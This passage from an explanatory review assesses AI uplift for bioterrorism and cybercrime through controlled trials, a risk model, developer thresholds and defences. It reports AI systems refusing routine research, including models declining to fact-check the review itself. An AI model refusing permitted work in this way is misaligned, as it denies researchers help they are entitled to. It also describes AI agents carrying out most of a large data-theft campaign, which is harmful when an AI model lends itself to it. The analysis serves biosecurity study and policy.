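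On a simple tally, the rocket's failure supports the incompetence argument, but the case also shows two ways AI can weaken that argument. The group needed fewer specialists, so it had fewer recruits who might have revealed the plot. It could also start investigating a failure at once by asking the model, whereas earlier plotters often had nobody safe to ask. Whether the model's diagnosis was any good is unknown.

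The clearest sign that less skilled attackers are doing more damage comes from computer crime. Anthropic states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases include a politically motivated hacker and several criminals seeking money, each of whom ran sustained campaigns against many victims. The company estimates that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

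This is still one company's judgement about cases it selected, without a comparison group, and the harm was stolen data and extortion, not deaths. But it makes sense that the effect would appear first in attacks on computer networks, because they take place almost entirely on computers. An AI system can carry out the steps itself instead of explaining them to someone who must then perform them, so the attacker needs less skill, as with a gun.

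The attackers remained careless. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's cases left the addresses and passwords of several of their own systems exposed. The same person's automated search for other people's passwords gave them access in most of the confirmed breaches linked to them. Their carelessness helped investigators understand the operation but did not prevent the thefts.

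## How much AI helps novices in controlled trials

In a controlled trial, researchers give an AI model to some people but not others and set both groups the same task. Known plots don't provide this comparison. The participants are volunteers who mean no harm, so a trial can test only some of the reasons attackers fail.

### How an uplift trial works

In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign novices to two groups, one allowed to use only the internet and the other allowed to use LLMs as well. People who choose to use AI might be keener or more able to begin with, and random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups.

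The task is a harmless stand-in that requires some of the same skills as the dangerous one. Researchers decide in advance what counts as success, and ideally the judges do not know which group each participant was in. Dividing the AI group's success rate by the internet group's gives a ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues call *U* and medical researchers call the risk ratio. A value of 1 means that AI made no difference.

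If very few people succeed in either group, one or two lucky participants can greatly change the ratio of success rates, as happened in the most important trial so far.

### The Active Site trial

The largest uplift trial in a working laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many were better prepared than a random member of the public.

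The researchers assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Everyone first had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using LLMs. Staff then told participants the goal of each task, but participants had to find a method and choose materials from a stock that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could try as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block some questions about biology.

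The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three "core" tasks. The figures for individual tasks come from a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up with basic instruments | 82% | 78% |
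| Core: keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up: taking a measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all the core tasks. The *P* value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three-quarters of the time. The trial therefore provided no evidence that AI helped novices complete the whole sequence.

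The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. The cell task came closest, with a *P* value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was wider (80 against 63 per cent) and statistically significant. This comparison deserves less weight because it is one of many and the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups. The AI group also finished the cell task about six days sooner.

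Hong and colleagues then divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that is ahead at one step tends to be ahead at the next. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

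### What the trial could not rule out

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had done so, that group's success rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than the internet group's 6.6 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI raising it from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent.

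The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Subject experts and practised forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes, a trial of this size had about a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, but only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

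Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it only suggests a modest benefit.

The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Only those who had passed the cell task could attempt to produce the virus, and 12 per cent of the internet group succeeded at both. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at those two tasks, about 2 per cent of the group would have completed all three core tasks, but 6.6 per cent did. A small minority did much better than the averages suggest, but there were too few of them to show how AI affected their results. On the cell task, the researchers found no sign that AI's effect depended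 on people's reasoning ability, experience of biology or experience with LLMs.

The internet group's results matter to the incompetence argument on their own. About one novice in 15 completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher or an AI model. More than half kept the cells alive, although many experts had expected that task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that people can learn basic bench skills fairly quickly.

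In a small pilot in 2024, Anthropic gave eight people some basic laboratory work and saw no benefit from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. A ten-person pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues in 2025 also found no significant difference between people with and without AI. Some people can evidently overcome inexperience in the laboratory without AI, at least when someone else provides the laboratory.

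Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote for METR, which evaluates AI models, that people had disagreed strongly before the trial about how often novices would succeed without AI. He said AI's small effect surprised most of the experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. But he thinks the trial covers only one threat, which is a novice using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

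### Bad advice and clumsy hands

In their reanalysis, SecureBio and RAND found that bad advice, as well as poor bench skills, held people back on the DNA task. The figures from Rodriguez and colleagues let readers follow all 77 members of the AI group.

| Outcome on the DNA task | People | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 22% |
| Used an unworkable plan in their last attempt | 31 | 40% |
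| Had a workable plan but failed at the bench | 17 | 22% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 16% |

The original analysis missed most of the bad plans because it counted a request as correct if it included the right materials. Many participants had also requested other materials and then used the wrong ones.

Nearly twice as many people failed because of bad plans as because of bench work, even though they planned entirely at a computer, where an LLM should be most useful. Hong and colleagues report that the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

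By a rough calculation, better advice might have doubled the AI group's success rate on this task. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan, and had succeeded as often as the 29 who did have one (12 of them, or 41 per cent), about 25 of the group's 77 members (32 per cent) would have completed the task. This estimate is optimistic because the people who followed bad advice may also have been clumsier. The gain in completing all three core tasks would have been smaller. Only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, so with nothing else changed, at most 14 (18 per cent) could have completed all three. That would still have been nearly three times the internet group's rate.

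Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models handled badly written questions much worse than newer models. An inept attacker is likely to ask bad questions, so a model that can make sense of them removes an obstacle the attacker may not notice. Because the 2026 models no longer make several of the old mistakes, the researchers think a new trial could find greater uplift. A correct answer helps only if a novice recognises it and acts on it, so this is still a prediction.

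The volunteers did not always use the models well. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. Those who used the models more did no better at the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show details that written answers leave out. Between the second week and the last, the AI group came to rate the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

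The obvious remedy is to repeat the trial with better models. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti would like a trial about every six months, and Active Site has said it is committed to repeating its own.

### Large gains at the computer

AI helps novices far more when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants worked on problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were from about the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. AI users did better on seven of the eight tests, and overall accuracy was just over 17 per cent with AI, compared with about 5 per cent without it.

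The paper reports this as "4.16×" more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The design was also less strict than the laboratory trial's. The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who did the coding tasks. The other ten answered the written questions and alternated between using AI and working without it. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain away such a large gain.

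One of the eight tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at SecureBio and elsewhere designed to measure how well people and models solve practical problems in virology lab work. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would be right 6 per cent of the time with four statements and 0.1 per cent with ten.

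| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with the internet only | 22.2% |
| Novices with 2025 LLMs | 27.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 by itself (September 2026) | 58% |

The novices without AI may have done little better than guessing, while those with AI outscored the experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their score is a low standard for comparison. The last figure comes from the document Anthropic published with the model, and the company's two previous models in the series had scored about the same.

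Models by themselves often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 per cent. Most of the novices tried to check what the models told them, but their own judgement often lowered their scores on these questions, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

The exception among the eight tests was a long design task, on which the AI group scored slightly lower than the internet group, 53 against 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper for this task, and they suspect that much of the benefit of AI lies in finding the right source. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so the result may be weak evidence about better models.

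AI models multiplied novices' scores on the virology test by more than five, but models of the same generation made no detectable difference to novices' chance of completing the laboratory sequence. Large gains on these tests therefore don't show that AI has removed much of what limits attackers. Bench skill is part of the reason for the gap, but people in a laboratory also have to do several things for themselves that the tests don't require.

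An expert writes each test question, includes the relevant facts and uses the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. Laboratory work also involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built on pictures from published papers may not capture, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new test in November 2026.

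In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants who said they were completely certain of an answer were right only about 45 per cent of the time with AI and about 35 per cent without it. AI made the novices better informed, but they were still poor at recognising when they were wrong. A mistake that loses one mark on a test can set laboratory work back by weeks.

### Plans on paper

Researchers can also study planning, which falls between test questions and bench work, by asking people to write a plan for a hypothetical attack and having experts look for flaws. RAND published an early trial of this kind in 2024. Its 36 participants included experts, students and novices, and their plans were no better with an LLM than with the internet alone. Some participants also had trouble with refusals because their models had the ordinary safeguards.

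OpenAI published a similar trial the same year with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students, some of whom could use a version of GPT-4 that was less likely to refuse questions. On a ten-point scale, the model improved the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. These results were reassuring about 2023 models, but later models were much more capable.

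Trial results had changed by mid-2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the company's Claude 4 models, with the safeguards removed, scored much higher than the group with only internet access and made substantially fewer critical errors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had only 8 to 10 members and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

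In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced that April, with PhD-level biologists who had no weapons expertise. It asked them to write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task that other scientists had already published. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make it fail. The 12 people who used the model made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for users of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the 12 made at least four, and the best procedure still had two, so none of the 12 procedures would have worked.

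Whether such a result shows uplift depends on the measure. People using the model made fewer fatal errors, but no one produced a workable plan with or without it. The error count is the better warning, since plans can improve for a long time before the first one works, but it is noisy in groups this small. Users of the still older Claude Opus 4.5 had made 5.6 errors, fewer than users of its successor, in a trial that gave them an extra day.

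In June, Anthropic reported on five three-person teams that had planned a hypothetical catastrophe with Claude Mythos 5. The teams said the model had helped them moderately or a great deal at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic calls these teams "non-expert", which seems to mean scientists without a background in weapons, so real novices would presumably have done worse.

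In a harmless exercise with the same model, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using LLMs, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Everyone in both exercises used AI, so the results do not measure uplift, but they suggest that a biologist with a good model and somebody skilled at using it can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge.

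The evidence is mixed on who gains most. In OpenAI's testing, experts seemed to gain more than students. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview mainly multiplies existing abilities, because weapons experts could use it to make largely feasible plans and the other scientists could not. But several experts who tested that model thought it helped most in the subjects the user knew least about. One of them suggested that people may overrate the model's help in subjects where they cannot see its mistakes, which could reconcile the two views.

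Anthropic observed the same thing in the tests of Mythos 5.1. The model gave optimistic plans and sometimes presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. If that is typical, AI makes skilled attackers more dangerous before it makes unskilled ones competent, and the argument that incompetence limits misuse will hold longest for complete beginners.

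All the measurements in this group since 2025 come from a company testing its own products on a handful of people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment by MCNAIR, urges Anthropic to run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

### What the volunteers did not have to do

The trials tested whether people lacked knowledge, could not plan the technical work or had poor laboratory skills, but many real plotters failed for other reasons. The volunteers in the Active Site trial worked lawfully in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped and stocked, so they never had to buy anything suspicious, hide what they were doing or decide whom to trust. Hong and colleagues also set the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into one project. They warn against concluding that a participant could have set up a laboratory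 or completed such a project alone.

The organisers selected partly for patience, accepting only people who were free for the whole eight weeks. They paid participants by the hour and promised a bonus for finishing. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. An attacker would have no staff expecting them at eight in the morning. The lone attackers who abandoned months of preparation on an impulse would probably have done badly in the trial, so its success rates are likely to be too high for people like them.

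The trial's figures may be too low for a patient attacker. The volunteers had 156 hours, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's scientists worked for years, and some volunteers might have succeeded with more time. The volunteers also began with a four-hour lesson, while a determined person could spend months learning to use a model well, or use software that others had built around it. Writing for METR, Righetti says nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

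## From a measured gain in skill to an estimate of risk

A trial can show how much better people do at a task when they have AI. Turning that gain into an estimate of risk also requires figures for how many people might attempt an attack, how often they would fail for other reasons, and how many people a successful attack would kill. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated each of these for one scenario, in which a lone actor or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti, who also helped lead the Active Site trial, published the model at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy.

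### Six factors

The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*.

*A* is the number of people who can afford the equipment. Righetti divides them into those with doctorates in laboratory biology, those with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and others. The figures come from American data on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world.

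*L* is the share who could make a known virus if they had a working laboratory and faced no risk of arrest. Righetti knew of no public trial that had measured this. He combined earlier estimates, error rates in other technical work, and a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

Patience has a large effect on *L*. Righetti assumes that, of the attackers willing to spend a month on the project, 32 per cent would still be working on it after three months and 8 per cent after a year. He drew on the histories of real plots and checked the pattern against studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. The typical survey respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months and 7 per cent after a year. On these figures, people who persist for at least a year account for 63 per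 cent of the graduates' expected successes. To raise the overall rate much, AI would therefore have to speed up the work enough to help people who give up after three to six months.

*O* is the share of those people who would also succeed outside a lawful laboratory, if they had to set up their own and avoid the police. To estimate this, Righetti compared several kinds of difficult crime, including 23 sophisticated heists, of which only five failed. He then raised his estimate because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable or determined.

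*R* is the share of capable people who would spend at least a month on such an attack in a given year. Righetti finds this especially hard to estimate. Survey answers for biologists ran from about 1 to 100 per million, and he treats even the lowest as too high.

*E* is the chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people, which he puts at 20 per cent. *D* is the number of deaths if that happens, about 2.5 million on average, based on the sizes of natural epidemics.

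| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory (*L*) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would also succeed outside one (*O*) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year (*R*) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Yearly chance of an attack (the product) | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.05% |

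The label on the third row differs from the one in Righetti's summary, which describes these figures as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped". The body of his report gives nearly the same figures as a success rate, and only that reading comes close to his totals. Treating the figures as a success rate implies that about 124,000 people could succeed, compared with about 306,000 under the summary's label. Righetti's middle estimate is 89,000, from simulations that repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range.

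The three chances in the last row add up to about 0.8 per cent a year. Multiplying that by the 20 per cent chance of an epidemic gives 0.16 per cent, close to the 0.15 per cent that Righetti reports.

### What happens when AI helps

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a trial finds that it raises the share of science graduates who can make the virus within three months from 1 to 11 per cent. In the second, it helps graduates write attack plans that judges appointed by the American national security community rate as satisfactory, with an average score of seven out of nine. Teams with only the internet had scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

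Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows middle estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| | Without the AI gains | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
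| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

"Expected" deaths are an average over many possible years, and in nearly all of them nobody would die this way. The risk comes from a small chance of a disaster that would probably kill hundreds of thousands or millions of people.

The figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are also medians of the simulation results, and a few very bad outcomes raise the averages above them. If the uncertainty is log-normal, the ranges imply averages about four times as high, roughly 8,000 and 58,000. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would normally use the average.

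The reviewers' broad agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they had read Righetti's draft and reasoning before giving their own figures. Some of their ranges also did not overlap. Such estimates are unstable too. With the AI gains, the experts' middle estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, but their middle estimate of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

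### Which assumptions matter most

The sevenfold rise in Righetti's estimate includes several changes that the trial in the scenario would not have measured. He assumes that AI good enough to help science graduates would also double the biologists' success rate and raise other people's tenfold. He also assumes that graduates and others would become twice as likely to try, because they would know they had a better chance. The planning help changes none of the numbers, because Righetti expects it to cancel out the lower average ability of the people who now get through the laboratory stage.

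The effect of each change can be worked out from his central figures. Each row below keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biology doctorates' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Others' success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

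The measured gain alone would roughly triple the risk. Applied last, the assumption about willingness adds nearly half a percentage point, though it would have added only 0.04 points if nobody's skill had improved. Righetti warns that ignoring this interaction could lead to a large underestimate of the risk. But the assumed doubling of willingness is his judgement, and no trial with harmless volunteers could test it.

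Righetti also assumes that biologists are ten times as likely to try as science graduates, partly because they are more aware of the possibility. Amodei instead believes that people with such skills are unusually unlikely to want mass murder. If biologists were a tenth as likely to try as graduates, the risk would start at about 0.04 per cent a year and rise to 0.9 per cent. The final figure would be close to Righetti's, but the increase would be 21-fold instead of sevenfold.

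The Active Site trial does not settle whether AI has reached Righetti's laboratory threshold. About 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, and the results were compatible with a rate as high as 17 per cent for people with AI, a gain of about 10 percentage points. The 6.6 per cent is not directly comparable with the 1 per cent Righetti assumed for science graduates, because the trial paid people to keep coming and set the tasks separately, while Righetti's figure allows for everyone who would give up.

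### Novices or experts

Assessors disagree about whose skill to measure. The main argument for measuring novices is that there are far more of them. Righetti's model has more than 130 times as many science graduates as people with biology doctorates, so a small gain among graduates could produce many more capable people. He also argues that many experts can probably do the work already, so AI would make less difference to them.

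The argument for testing experts is that they will probably benefit from AI first, because they can catch a model's mistakes. If assessors wait for a trial to show that novices succeed, they may miss years in which AI is already helping more dangerous people. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists were not novices, and neither was the sender of the anthrax letters, if the FBI identified the right person.

Righetti's figures support both arguments, at different stages. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk before the gains from AI and about a fifth afterwards. A tool that doubled the biologists' success rate would raise the yearly risk from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent. A tool that helped only science graduates would have to raise their success rate from 1 to about 5 per cent to add as much risk. Early on, a modest gain for specialists could therefore add as much risk as a large gain for beginners.

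People with partial training may matter more than either group. Someone who has laboratory experience but lacks one piece of knowledge could benefit greatly from an answer that would be useless to a beginner. The model's three groups don't distinguish these people, because a graduate with years of laboratory experience falls in the same group as one with none.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. Lone actors gain mostly information and help correcting mistakes, but they still have to do the physical work. Organised groups can divide that work among members, and insiders may already have access other attackers lack. States may gain little in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter when they have specialists and advanced laboratories to use it.

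When evaluators choose a test, they often also choose what kind of attacker to consider, without saying so. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that automated tests, attempts by experts to misuse a model, and uplift trials all involve assumptions about the attacker. It asks evaluators to describe the kind of person they have in mind. The results of a trial of undergraduates, for instance, may be a poor guide to what a team of chemists could do with the same model.

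### Compared with what

The choice of baseline can change the answer as much as the choice of participants. Anthropic's planning trials compared its models with the internet alone. A company deciding whether to release one more model may care more about what attackers can already get from its competitors.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes the second approach. Reflection tested whether its model, Beam, helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The trial had 20 participants, one of them a major outlier, and found no statistically significant difference. Reflection concluded that neither model offered novices material uplift. Such a small trial cannot support that conclusion, and comparing two models cannot by itself show whether both help novices more than the internet does.

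Comparing each model with the last one can also hide a large change. Suppose that five successive models each increase attackers' chance of success by a fifth. No single release would look alarming, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.5 (1.2 to the power of five). A developer therefore needs to compare a new model with having no AI to know how much risk AI has added overall, and with the previous model to know how much the new release would add.

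### What test scores add

Most tests of AI models involve no human participants. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), a researcher with about 15 years in and around biodefence, introduces a review of how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. In Righetti's model, a test of biological knowledge is evidence mainly about *L*, and only indirect evidence, because a person still has to use the answers. It doesn't measure how many people would try.

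*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a gap between how much models help with parts of an attack and how much they help with a complete one. Models provide a great deal of information, and many of the tests that measure this have no room left for higher scores. They also help substantially with design, where test scores are still rising. But their effect on a complete attack appears small and uncertain, and has not risen steadily from one model to the next. The most relevant evidence comes from trials with experts, which only Anthropic has run and nobody else can replicate.

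A test on which every new model scores nearly full marks cannot show whether the newest one is more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which looked at eight companies, found that models quickly reach such scores on published tests, including tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many questions no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, but that recent models had improved most on hard questions thought to be relevant to real risks. High scores are therefore a reason to run better trials, and low scores on the hard questions would be some reassurance, but neither can be converted directly into a number of attacks.

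### How developers set thresholds

AI developers describe in advance a capability that would require stronger safeguards, then judge whether each new model has it. They do not usually publish a yearly probability of disaster.

Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to make a weapon, although it had not shown that the model could do so. Under this rule, a developer must add safeguards unless it can rule out the danger. Ruling it out becomes harder as models improve and the easy tests lose their value, so a developer that follows the rule will add safeguards before anyone has demonstrated uplift in a laboratory.

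By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

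The incompetence argument is mostly about CB-1, the threshold for people with basic training. Anthropic already treats its best models as having crossed it, although no laboratory trial has yet shown that AI lets novices complete the whole task. Its less clear-cut decisions now concern teams that are already skilled. *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that those decisions depend mostly on weaknesses people observed while working with the model, such as poor strategic judgement and badly calibrated advice. These observations are more realistic than a written test, but they take more labour and leave more room for interpretation.

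The wording of a threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading the new version is harder to reach, since a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best member. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among its policy changes.

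A single threshold also gives little guidance about a model that is close to it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections against new weapons as well as known ones, even though it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. The essay proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on whether a model removes particular obstacles. These levels would fit the evidence better than a yes-or-no verdict, because AI has so far helped much more with some stages than with others.

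OpenAI also uses levels of capability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which led the company to strengthen its protections. OpenAI's policy counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti argues that his AI scenario would qualify, since it adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. His figure takes into account how unlikely the event is, while OpenAI's definition considers only how bad it would be. But the epidemic he has in mind would far exceed OpenAI's threshold if it happened.

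### The costs of being wrong

Governments have overestimated this kind of threat before. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq on the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, which he might give to terrorists. About 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members died in the invasion and the conflict that followed. The war also helped create a real, though smaller, threat by helping to bring together some of Saddam's former officials and members of al-Qaeda, whose Iraqi branch went on to set off chlorine bombs.

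Some terrorism researchers worry that warnings about AI could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Money and attention spent on AI-enabled terrorism cannot go to other work, including defence against cyberattacks by hostile states and criminals, which may be more likely and more harmful. Repeating a warning often can also make the danger seem better established than it is. Warnings may even give attackers ideas, as they did with al-Qaeda and biological weapons.

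But the Iraq war is a poor guide to the burden imposed by most AI safeguards, which mainly inconvenience legitimate users. That inconvenience is easier to measure. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, tested 16 AI configurations on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The configurations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Some would therefore obstruct ordinary research, and some would provide little protection.

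Turner ran into the problem when trying to have AI agents check the facts in the review. Nearly every model refused to continue with the subject, so the checking had to be done by hand. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in sensitive areas such as virology.

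Anthropic could reverse most of its precautions within months, whereas nobody can recall a contagious disease after its release. This difference is a good reason to adopt adjustable safeguards that impose little burden before the evidence is conclusive. It does not justify every precaution, because slower medical research can also lead to deaths, which are just as irreversible. The difference matters more for models that anyone can download, since a developer cannot add safeguards to copies that other people already have.

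Righetti's estimates give a rough idea of what a safeguard might be worth. He values a life at about $8.75 million, based on an American government figure, so 12,000 extra expected deaths a year equal a loss of about $100 billion. A safeguard that removed a tenth of that added risk would be worth about $10 billion a year, or about $5 billion on the reviewers' middle estimates. The ranges are too wide to base a policy on either sum alone, but they show why a moderately expensive safeguard can be worthwhile even if an attack in any year is very unlikely.

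Righetti recommends "action, but not overreaction", and compares targeted safeguards to fitting seat belts instead of banning cars. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 per cent of whom thought AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. However, many of them may be relying on the same limited evidence.

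### Defences that work whatever the attacker's skill

Some defences do not depend on knowing how competent attackers are. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and customers, which could stop both novices and experts. In Righetti's model, screening lowers *O*, the share who succeed outside a lawful laboratory.

Suppose better screening halved *O* for every group. The yearly chance of an epidemic would fall from 0.16 to 0.08 per cent without the AI gains, and from 1.14 to 0.57 per cent with them. Screening would therefore prevent about seven times as much risk with the gains as without them. A government can invest in screening before it knows how much AI helps attackers, and the investment is more valuable if AI helps them a lot.

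Screening is not completely independent of skill, since Righetti expects biologists to get past it more often than other people. It was also incomplete when he wrote, because the law did not require companies to follow government guidelines and practice varied. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, September 2026) still described gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules for risky research. Anthropic has supported stronger screening, which suggests that at least one developer does not expect its own safeguards to be enough.

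Outbreak detection works at a later stage. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test sewage for new viruses. Early detection gives health authorities more time to isolate patients and develop tests, treatments and vaccines. In the model, this lowers both *E*, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and *D*, the number of people the epidemic kills. If early detection halved both, expected deaths would fall by three-quarters, regardless of who released the virus or how they learned to make it.

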